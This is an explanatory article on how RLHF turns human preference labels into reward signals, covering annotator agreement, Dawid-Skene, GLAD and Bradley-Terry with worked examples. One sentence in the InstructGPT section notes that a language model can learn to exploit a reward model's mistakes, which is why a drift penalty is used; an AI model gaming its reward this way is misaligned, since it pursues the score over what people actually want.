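# Inferring a true preference from human labels: what the Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry models assume, and what reward models learn when the assumptions fail

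## How do human comparisons become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where a program cannot check the answer, such as writing an engaging story. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that developers who use automatic checks for mathematics and coding still need human preferences for many other tasks.

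Human annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a single numerical score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

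Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The reward model was the imitation-trained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training widened the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. Training depends only on this gap, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. During the final step, the team also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the language model drifted far from its starting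 point, because otherwise it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In that work, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses come from one person at one sitting, so they are far from 36 separate pieces of evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples instead of learning a general pattern) after a single pass through the data. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step prevented this.

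Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can do this by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. The method is simpler and requires less compute than training a separate reward model. The paper still explicitly assumes that people's preferences come from a hidden reward function. In DPO, the language model's own probabilities serve as that function, and bad labels do the same kind of damage as they do to a separate reward model.

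Labels increasingly come from language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models labelled other pairs using the human-checked pairs as examples. An annotator can therefore be a model, but below, "annotator" means a person unless otherwise indicated.

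### What a preference dataset contains

Each entry in a comparison dataset has at least a prompt, two responses and a label. Datasets differ considerably in what else they record, and this limits what anyone can do with the labels later.

Many pairs have only one label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) usually collected one judgement per pair, because a fixed budget then covers more pairs. Its annotators used a 9-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Other developers ask how much better the preferred answer is, and they disagree about whether to allow ties. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, by Lambert, reports that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an 8-point scale with no midpoint, which forced a choice, while public leaderboards have let people call the two answers equal. Lambert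 adds that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards much of this detail.

MultiPref, an unusually rich public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 pairs, each with two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). The 227 annotators could declare a tie or mark a preference as clear or slight. Ties make up about 26% of the labels in the slightly shortened version that *ResponseRank* uses. MultiPref also records which annotator gave each label. Its official labels come from a majority vote.

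NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 combines its labels in a more elaborate way. For the first release, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the first three differed widely on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. The labelling company also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others or whom it considered "untrusted". In total, about half of all annotations were removed.

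A second release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), added direct comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, to prevent neutral answers. The team then averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings were more than two points apart. Averaging still produced ties in 22% of the remaining pairs, which the team also discarded. In total, about 30% of pairs were excluded from reward model training. The later HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators, follows the same rule.

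In *Whose Gold?*, a study of how much the choice of annotators changes the labels, Jha (2026) notes that HelpSteer2 originally came without annotator identities, so nobody could estimate how reliable each annotator was. Jha also looked at PRISM, a dataset in which each conversation has a single participant, so nobody can measure how much people disagree about the same item. Both gaps are hard to repair after the data has been collected.

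### How often annotators agree

The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work two years earlier, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of pairs and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates leave considerable doubt about any one label.

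More recently, Jha found much lower agreement, with the two experts assigned to a MultiPref pair disagreeing 50.1% of the time. MultiPref counts a tie as an answer, which creates more ways to disagree, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out every pair on which someone was indifferent. The responses, prompts and instructions also differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that annotators have got worse.

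Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 is the agreement chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and reports low values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 ratings.

The raw HelpSteer2 comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar answers and dropping the widely spread pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878, the figure for the published comparisons. Labels selected for agreeing with each other will agree whether or not they are right, so the higher figure reflects the selection at least as much as the annotators. Selection also doesn't always help the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out low-confidence labels, accuracy fell,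 and leaving out the annotators with poor agreement rates brought no gain.

### What happens to a 3-to-2 vote

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. The developer has to turn these votes into a training signal for a reward model.

| What the developer does | What enters training |
|---|---|
| Keeps every label | Five examples: A wins three, B wins two |
| Takes the majority | One example: A wins |
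| Averages the votes | One example: A wins with a weight of 0.6 |
| Discards disputed pairs | Nothing |
| Fits a model of the annotators | One example: A wins with a probability that depends on who voted for it |

If the reward model were trained on this pair alone, it would learn to give A a 60% chance of winning under both the first and third options, though five separate examples carry five times the weight of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses fractions of this kind. Majority voting instead records A as the certain winner, so training on the pair keeps pushing A's predicted chance of winning toward 100%. A developer who buys only one label per pair also records a certain winner, and if the label comes from one of these five people at random, there is a 40% chance that the winner is B.

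This holds only partly for trained reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every label. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the first model gave that choice a 79% chance on average, and the second gave it 67%. So keeping the dissenting labels does make a reward model less confident. But both models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs with wide agreement, so their confidence did not reflect how much the annotators disagreed.

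Averaging can also change the winner. If the three people who chose A found it slightly better (-1 each) and the two who chose B found it much better (+3 each), the mean is +0.6 and B wins. The HelpSteer2 rule keeps only the three most similar answers, which are the -1s, so it discards the two strong objections and A appears to win unanimously. Whether a divided pair is counted as unanimous or dropped can also depend on how many people the vendor asked. If the vendor had asked only three people and they had answered -1, -1 and +1, the average would have rounded to zero and the pair would have been dropped.

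Even plain majority voting needs a rule for breaking ties. The two experts on each MultiPref pair split about half the time, so the choice of rule can greatly affect the "expert majority." Jha tried several rules and found that the expert and crowd majorities picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule.

The last row of the table requires annotator identities. *RE-PO* (2025) uses those in MultiPref to estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. It finds that most are reliable and gives less weight to the labels of the rest. This weighting can reverse the 3-to-2 vote, assuming that one response is better, that A and B are equally likely to be it, and that annotators err independently. If all five annotators are right 75% of the time, A is better with 75% probability, because the two votes for B cancel two of the three for A. If the three who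 chose A are right only 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 90% of the time, the probability that A is better falls to 4%.

### The idea of a latent truth

The 60% and the 75% come from the same five votes. The 60% is the share of these annotators who like A more, while the 75% is the chance that A is better, which makes sense only if there is a fact for the annotators to be right or wrong about. That supposed fact is called the latent truth, a correct label or score that nobody observes but that a statistical model assumes underlies the recorded judgements.

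The Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry models are the most widely used for inferring a true preference from human labels. Dawid-Skene infers a hidden correct label for each item and how often each annotator makes each kind of error. Bradley-Terry, which underlies both standard reward models and DPO, infers a hidden score for each response and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds that one response is preferred to the other. Simpler rules often assume a hidden true preference too, but implicitly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped pairs whose labels were widely spread because annotators could not establish the "ground-truth preference" with confidence, which presumes that each pair has one.

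How far we can trust an inferred truth depends first on whether the annotators are competent, meaning more likely than not to give the label treated as true in the model. Agreement rates cannot establish this, because people can agree on a mistake. Researchers usually check competence by comparing annotators' labels with experts' labels or their own, but in the summarisation project the researchers agreed with the annotators slightly more often (77%) than with each other (73%).

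Extra votes help most when annotators err independently. On pairs with enough labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that one annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the annotators erred independently, the three-label figure would have been about 81%. The shortfall could mean that annotators tend to err on the same pairs, or that the researchers also made mistakes. The agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

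The hardest question is whether a comparison has one correct answer at all. Stiennon and colleagues describe a case where seven annotators compared two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to help. One summary captured the general idea but included doubts the writer had never quite expressed. The other was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. Taking the majority vote as the truth means counting the other three choices as errors, though it is hard to say what those annotators got wrong.

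## How does Dawid-Skene infer a true label from conflicting annotators?

The Dawid-Skene model comes from medicine, where a single right answer is more plausible than it is when people compare two summaries of a post about a wedding dress. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to measure how often each clinician makes mistakes in a patient's record, even when nobody knows the true answer. In their data, five anaesthetists read the same forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated all the patients three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints all 315 ratings. Many patients got the same rating every time,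 but patient 36 got four 3s and three 4s.

Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true classes nor the anaesthetists' error rates, so they estimated both together. They could have found each anaesthetist's error rates by counting if they had known the true classes, or worked out each patient's most likely class if they had known the error rates.

### The model and its assumptions

Each item i, which can be a patient or a pair of responses, has one hidden true label out of K possible labels. The model has two sets of unknown numbers:

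- πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k. It serves as the prior, the probability of each label before anyone votes.
- θⱼ(k, m) is the probability that annotator j answers m when the true label is k. For each annotator, these probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each answer.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to the anaesthetists' data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimate that when a patient's true class is 1, the first anaesthetist answers 1 with probability 0.86, 2 with probability 0.10, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.02 each. These four probabilities are one row of that anaesthetist's confusion matrix.

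If yᵢⱼ is the answer that annotator j gave on item i, the probability of all the answers on that item is

P(answers on item i) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

To calculate it, suppose that the true label is k. Multiply together the probabilities that each annotator would answer as they did, and multiply the result by πₖ. Then do the same for every other possible label and add up the results, because the true label is unknown. Annotators who skipped the item are left out of the product. Multiplying across all the items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset:

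L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Fitting the model means finding the π and θ that make L as large as possible.

Every annotator's term in the sum over k uses the same k, so the model assumes one true answer. Under this assumption, when two people answer differently, at least one of them has made an error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to preference labels, where the true label can be "first response better", "second response better" or "tie". They assume that a latent true preference exists, but add that this is meant to combine conflicting labels into a coherent signal, not to force a single objectively correct answer. This softer reading doesn't change the equations, so the confusion matrix of an annotator with unusual tastes still records many errors.

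The product over j is valid only if annotators' answers are conditionally independent, as the model assumes. This means that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. The assumption is doubtful even in the 1979 data, because the model treats the first anaesthetist's three readings of a form as independent evidence, and someone who misreads a form once may well misread it again. A later section covers what happens when different annotators make the same mistakes.

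The likelihood L does not favor accurate annotators over inaccurate ones. With two labels, swapping the true labels while keeping the votes fixed turns an annotator who is right 90% of the time into one who is right 10% of the time, and L stays the same. The assumption that annotators are mostly right therefore has to come from outside the likelihood. Swartz and colleagues require each anaesthetist to be more likely to give the true class than any particular wrong one. Starting the calculation from the majority vote builds in a similar assumption.

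### Weighing votes when the accuracies are known

In the simplest version, the one-coin model, there are two labels, A and B, and annotator j is right with probability pⱼ whichever label is true. The annotator therefore votes for A with probability pⱼ when A is true and 1 − pⱼ when B is true. This makes a vote for A pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) times as likely when A is true as when B is true.

Because the annotators err independently, these ratios multiply. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds that A is true are the product of pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) over everyone who said A, divided by the same product over everyone who said B. In logarithms, each vote adds log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) to the total for its label, and the label with the larger total is more likely to be true. If A is more common than B, A's total starts at log(π/(1 − π)) instead of zero, where π is the share of items on which A is true.

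Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first says A and the others say B. The first annotator's odds of being right are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the odds for each of the others are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds for A are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A is true with probability 0.8, even though most annotators said B. On the log scale, the first annotator's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so it would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the first. The same rule gave the 4% in the earlier 3-to-2 vote.

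Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average than this weighted vote, provided that the annotators err independently and the weights are correct. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. An annotator who is always right gets infinite weight, so no number of fallible annotators can outvote them.

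With a full confusion matrix, a vote's weight can also depend on which answer the annotator gave. Suppose an annotator who favors whichever response comes first says "first" 90% of the time when the first response is better and 60% of the time when the second is better. A vote for "first" multiplies the odds that the first response is better by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while a vote for "second" multiplies the odds that the second is better by 0.4/0.1 = 4. Under the one-coin model, the annotator would have an average accuracy of 65%, and a vote would multiply the odds by about 1.9 in favor of whichever response they chose.

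Pullin and colleagues found a pattern like this among five dentists who checked dental X-rays for decay. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, and the fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising healthy teeth. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. A single accuracy for each dentist, combining healthy and decayed teeth, would hide this difference.

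The drawback of the extra detail is that each annotator needs K(K − 1) separate probabilities. For the anaesthetists, this means estimating 60 probabilities, plus three for the prior, from 315 ratings. Pullin and colleagues also tried a restricted version that gives each anaesthetist one accuracy per true class and treats all wrong answers as equally likely. They slightly prefer this version in their text, but in their figures the full matrices better predict patients left out of the fit, with an estimated score of −234.0 against −245.7 (higher is better).

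### Estimating accuracies and labels together

When the accuracies are unknown, Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two updates. The expectation step takes the current π and θ as correct and calculates the probability that item i's true label is k:

γᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ÷ (the same expression summed over all labels)

This is the vote-weighing rule from above for any number of labels. The maximisation step then takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates everything else:

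θⱼ(k, m) = (sum of γᵢ(k) over the items that annotator j labelled m) ÷ (sum of γᵢ(k) over all the items that annotator j labelled)

πₖ = average of γᵢ(k) over all items

This step counts cases as if the true labels were known, but with fractions. A patient with a 70% chance of being in class 3 counts as 0.7 of a class-3 case, and the other 0.3 is divided among the other classes. In the one-coin model, the first formula simplifies so that an annotator's accuracy is the average probability that their labels are right.

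A small example shows how this can overturn a majority. Annotators P, Q and R label the same ten pairs. All three agree on five pairs, Q alone disagrees on two, R alone disagrees on two, and P alone disagrees on one. We use the one-coin model, give both labels equal prior probability, and start by treating the majority as right. P's estimated accuracy is then 9/10, while Q and R have 8/10 each.

In the first round, P's votes have a ratio of 9 and those of Q and R have a ratio of 4. Where P disagrees with both, the odds that P is right are 9/(4 × 4), or 9/16, a probability of 36%. Where only Q or only R disagrees, the votes of Q and R cancel and P is right with probability 90%. Where all three agree, they are right with probability 99.3%. P's new accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the ten pairs, (5 × 0.993 + 4 × 0.9 + 0.36)/10, or about 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.76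 for Q and R. In the second round, these new accuracies raise the probability that P is right where it disagrees with both from 36% to 45%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of P | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Accuracy of Q and of R | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| Chance that P is right where only Q or only R disagrees | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Chance that P is right where P stands alone | 36% | 45% | 72% |

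The chance that P was right when disagreeing with both Q and R passes 50% in the fourth round and eventually settles at 72%. It rises because P agrees with each of them on seven pairs, while Q and R agree with each other on only six. If Q and R were the accurate ones, they would agree with each other more often than that.

But this evidence is thin. If P had also disagreed with the other two annotators on one of the five unanimous pairs, all three would have had the same record, and Dawid-Skene would have chosen the majority label for every pair.

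Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", but it is sure only in the sense that no round lowers the likelihood. The estimates improve until no small change would raise the likelihood further, though a very different set of estimates may still have a higher one. Such a stopping point is called a local optimum, and where EM stops depends on where it starts. In the example above, starting with the assumption that everyone is usually wrong leads to the mirror-image answer, with every label reversed and exactly the same likelihood. People therefore often run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, though this can't choose between two mirror images.

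### What happened to patient 36

Dawid and Skene's estimates put patient 36 in class 4 with probability 1.00 (to two decimals), although four of the seven ratings were 3s. A minority can be right, as with P's vote, but a probability this close to 1 is suspicious.

The second anaesthetist gave only three patients a 4, and EM puts all three in class 4, including patient 2, who got five 3s and only two 4s. The estimated probability that this anaesthetist gives a class-3 patient a 4 is therefore zero. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual ratings, a 4 from this anaesthetist rules out class 3, whatever the others say. The next round of counting then produces the same zero.

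EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, and the usual remedy is a prior on each annotator's accuracy. Pullin and colleagues' software starts, in effect, with eight imaginary judgements per annotator for each true label, 60% of them correct. With two labels, an annotator who has correctly labelled all three items with a given true label gets an estimated accuracy on that label of (3 + 4.8)/(3 + 8), or 71%, instead of 100%. The prior matters less as real judgements accumulate. Pullin and colleagues also describe a version that learns what is typical of all the annotators and pulls each person's estimates towards it.

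With the default prior, the model moves patient 2 to class 3, with probability 0.98, and also moves patient 36 to class 3. The class remains noticeably uncertain for only five of the 45 patients.

The inferred class for a disputed patient can still depend on the prior. When Swartz and colleagues assumed that all wrong answers were equally likely, they put patient 36 in class 3 with a probability of 94% to 98%. When they assumed that wrong answers close to the true class were more common than distant ones, the probability fell to between 60% and 78%. For patient 3, who had four 2s and three 1s, the same change reversed the result, lowering the probability of class 2 from at least 78% to less than 50%. Both assumptions are reasonable, and there are too few ratings to determine which is better. Swartz and colleagues recommend trying several priors and comparing the results.

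### When some items are harder than others

Dawid-Skene assumes an annotator has the same chance of error on every item with the same true label. This is unrealistic for preference labels, because some pairs contain an obviously bad response and others contain two nearly equal ones.

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which estimates how hard each item is. For two labels, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

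P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty. The weight of a vote, log(p/(1 − p)), is αᵢβⱼ. On an extremely hard item, β is close to zero and even the best annotator is guessing. An annotator with zero ability is guessing on every item, and one with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label. The expectation step works as before. No simple formula gives the best abilities and difficulties in the maximisation step, so GLAD uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts each value in the direction that most improves the fit.

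Whitehill and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated annotators and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All annotators labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper reports 25 good annotators for each bad one, but majority voting would almost never fail with such a group, so the ratio must be reversed.

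Dawid-Skene does poorly in this test because the easy images raise the bad annotators' measured accuracy. Over all the images, bad annotators are right 77% of the time and good ones 97.5%, so a good annotator's vote counts as much as about three bad annotators' votes. On the hard images alone, it should count as much as about 18. GLAD gives little weight to a correct answer on an easy image, so its ability estimates depend mostly on the hard images. The labels change because of these better ability estimates. An item's difficulty multiplies every vote on that item by the same amount, so if both labels are equally likely beforehand, it affects how confident the result is but not which label is chosen.

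The simulation was designed to make difficulty matter. On real photographs, GLAD's labels for whether a smile was genuine matched expert judgements 78% of the time, against 72% for majority voting. That comparison didn't include Dawid-Skene, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty and how much from weighting annotators.

Whitehill and colleagues also ran EM from 50 random starting points and got almost the same accuracy each time. But none of those starting points gave any annotator a negative ability, so the test provides little evidence about whether EM can end up in the mirror-image solution.

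*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how well each item separates good annotators from bad ones and how easy it is to guess. All these models still assume that each item has a true label. If annotators disagree about a pair because their preferences differ, GLAD can only treat the pair as difficult or the annotators as less able.

### Learning from the items themselves

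Dawid-Skene uses only the annotators' votes, not the content of the items they judged, so every item has the same prior π. A joint model replaces π with the prediction of a classifier that estimates the label from the item's content. For preference labels, the classifier could be a reward model that takes both responses as input.

The expectation step now combines the classifier's prediction with the votes. If the classifier gives A a 90% chance and the only annotator, who is right 75% of the time, says B, the odds for A are 9 × 1/3 = 3. A is still the more likely label, at 75%. The maximisation step re-estimates the annotators' accuracies as before and also retrains the classifier on the new label probabilities. The next round uses the better classifier to help estimate the annotators' accuracies.

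The model can then estimate the accuracy of annotators who never label the same item, because the classifier links their work through similar items. This helps with the many preference datasets that have one label per pair, if they record who gave each label. But the classifier learns from the same annotators it is used to evaluate. If most of them prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the classifier can learn to predict that longer answers are better, and the model will then give less weight to the annotators who disagree.

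## How does Bradley-Terry turn comparisons into a reward?

Most developers do not combine a reward model with Dawid-Skene. They train it directly on the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry model, without estimating anyone's accuracy. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model's formula is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The function on the right is the sigmoid, σ, so the formula is often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The odds that A beats B are e to the power of the gap, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

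The German logician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in 1929 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula. One is to look for the sensible formula with the fewest arithmetic operations. The model's simplicity helps explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that annotators choose the way the model assumes.

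### Deriving the formula from noisy judgements

The usual derivation assumes that an annotator perceives each response's score with some random noise added, and chooses the response with the higher total:

U(A) = r(A) + noise, U(B) = r(B) + noise

The two noise terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)).

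Let a = e^(r(A)) and b = e^(r(B)). The probability that U(B) is below x is then exp(−b e^(−x)), and the probability density of U(A) at x is a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)). A wins with a total of x if U(A) equals x and U(B) is lower. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every possible x gives

P(A beats B) = ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b)e^(−x)) dx = a/(a + b)

If the first a in the integrand were a + b, the integrand would be a Gumbel density, which integrates to 1. The integral is therefore a/(a + b). Dividing the top and bottom by a gives the sigmoid formula.

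Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 psychological argument for Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards a Gumbel distribution for most common kinds of stimulus. If it is their average, its distribution tends towards a normal distribution, which leads to a model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice between Gumbel and normal noise hardly matters in practice, because with suitable scaling the two models' probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. The assumption that the noise is independent and equally large everywhere matters much more.

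### From likelihood to training loss

If the labels are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. Maximising this product is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. This is the standard training loss for reward models. DPO uses it too, but calculates r from the language model's own probabilities.

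A pair contributes 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when the winner is behind by 2. Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result, which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. Labels that contradict a confident prediction therefore have the most influence, whether the prediction or the label is wrong.

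### An example with three responses

Suppose that annotators compare three responses to one prompt, with 30 labels for each pair.

| Pair | Votes | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 20–10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| A against C | 24–6 | 4 | 1.39 |

The first two gaps add up to the third (apart from rounding), so the scores 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C fit all the votes. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would have predicted the 24–6 split from the other two pairs.

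If A and C had instead tied 15–15, no set of scores could match all three results. The maximum-likelihood scores give each response as many expected wins as it actually had, which is 35 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C. Those scores are 0.225 for A, 0 for B and −0.225 for C. With them, the model predicts that A beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 56% of the time and A beats C 61% of the time, which matches none of the three results.

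Adding ten points to all three scores in the original example would not change the predicted preferences, and the same is true of any reward model. Statisticians therefore usually choose one set of scores by convention. *Ludometrics* (2018), a work on measuring luck in games, requires the scores to add up to zero, which here gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt and still fit the labels equally well. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a minimum score for an acceptable answer.

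### When every vote goes the same way

Now suppose that annotators compare only A and C, and all 30 choose A. A gap of 3 gives this result a probability of 23%, a gap of 5 gives 82% and a gap of 10 gives 99.9%. A larger gap always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Comparisons with other responses can prevent this. If A still beats B 20–10 and B still beats C 20–10, a 30–0 vote for A over C produces a gap of only 2.29, or a 91% chance that A wins. C sometimes beat B and B sometimes beat A, which limits how far apart A and C can be. The general condition, which Hamilton and colleagues give, is that however one divides the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

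Preference datasets almost never meet this condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In reward model training, a response usually appears in just one comparison. If that comparison has only one label, the vote is automatically unanimous, and a model that could score every response separately would push the score gap in every such pair towards infinity.

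A reward model can't set each response's score independently, because the same network calculates every score from the text. If the longer answer wins in one pair and loses in another, the two labels partly cancel out. Sun and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a network of this kind can learn the true preference probabilities even from sparse comparisons. The proof assumes that a sufficiently smooth reward function generated the labels.

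The network can still become overconfident. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are always one-sided. An alternative, identity preference optimisation, aims for a fixed gap and stops widening it once it reaches that size.

Fractional labels also keep the gap finite. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss −z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap), where z is the degree of support for the first response. For the earlier 3-to-2 vote, z is 0.6 and the best-fitting gap is 0.41. The paper suggests defining the annotation option "slightly better" as "75% of the population would prefer this response", which corresponds to a z of 0.75 and a gap of 1.10.

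### What the noise could be

The derivation above doesn't specify where the noise comes from. The 20–10 vote for A over B gives a gap of 0.69 regardless of why ten people chose B, but what the gap means depends on their reasons.

Perhaps individual annotators waver, and each of the 30 would choose A two times out of three if asked repeatedly. The gap then measures how strongly a typical annotator leans towards A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth learning. But they point out that the model can't distinguish this person from someone who answers without having an opinion, or whose answer depends on which response comes first. They also found that inconsistency was biased in particular directions in two datasets, so it would not average out. Removing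 the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts.

Alternatively, nobody wavers but people want different things. Sun and colleagues derive the model this way, from three assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has a fixed utility.
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and always chooses the response with the higher total.
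- The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair, which is what independent Gumbel biases produce.

The randomness then comes entirely from which annotator labels the pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, similarly treat a label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences, and argue that developers widely rely on this assumption without noticing it. They add that a preference comparison typically has no "true label", because people can legitimately disagree. On this reading, the gap depends on how many people prefer A but not on how much they care. If two-thirds of people mildly prefer A, the gap is the same 0.69 whether the other third mildly prefers B or finds A offensive.

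*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* defends the random-draw assumption by appealing to the wisdom of crowds, but the comparison is misleading. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The ox's weight didn't depend on what the crowd thought, but the share of people who prefer A is determined by their opinions. A large random sample will estimate that share closely even if the crowd is badly wrong about which answer is accurate. The sample also has to represent the population, which is doubtful for the 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT.

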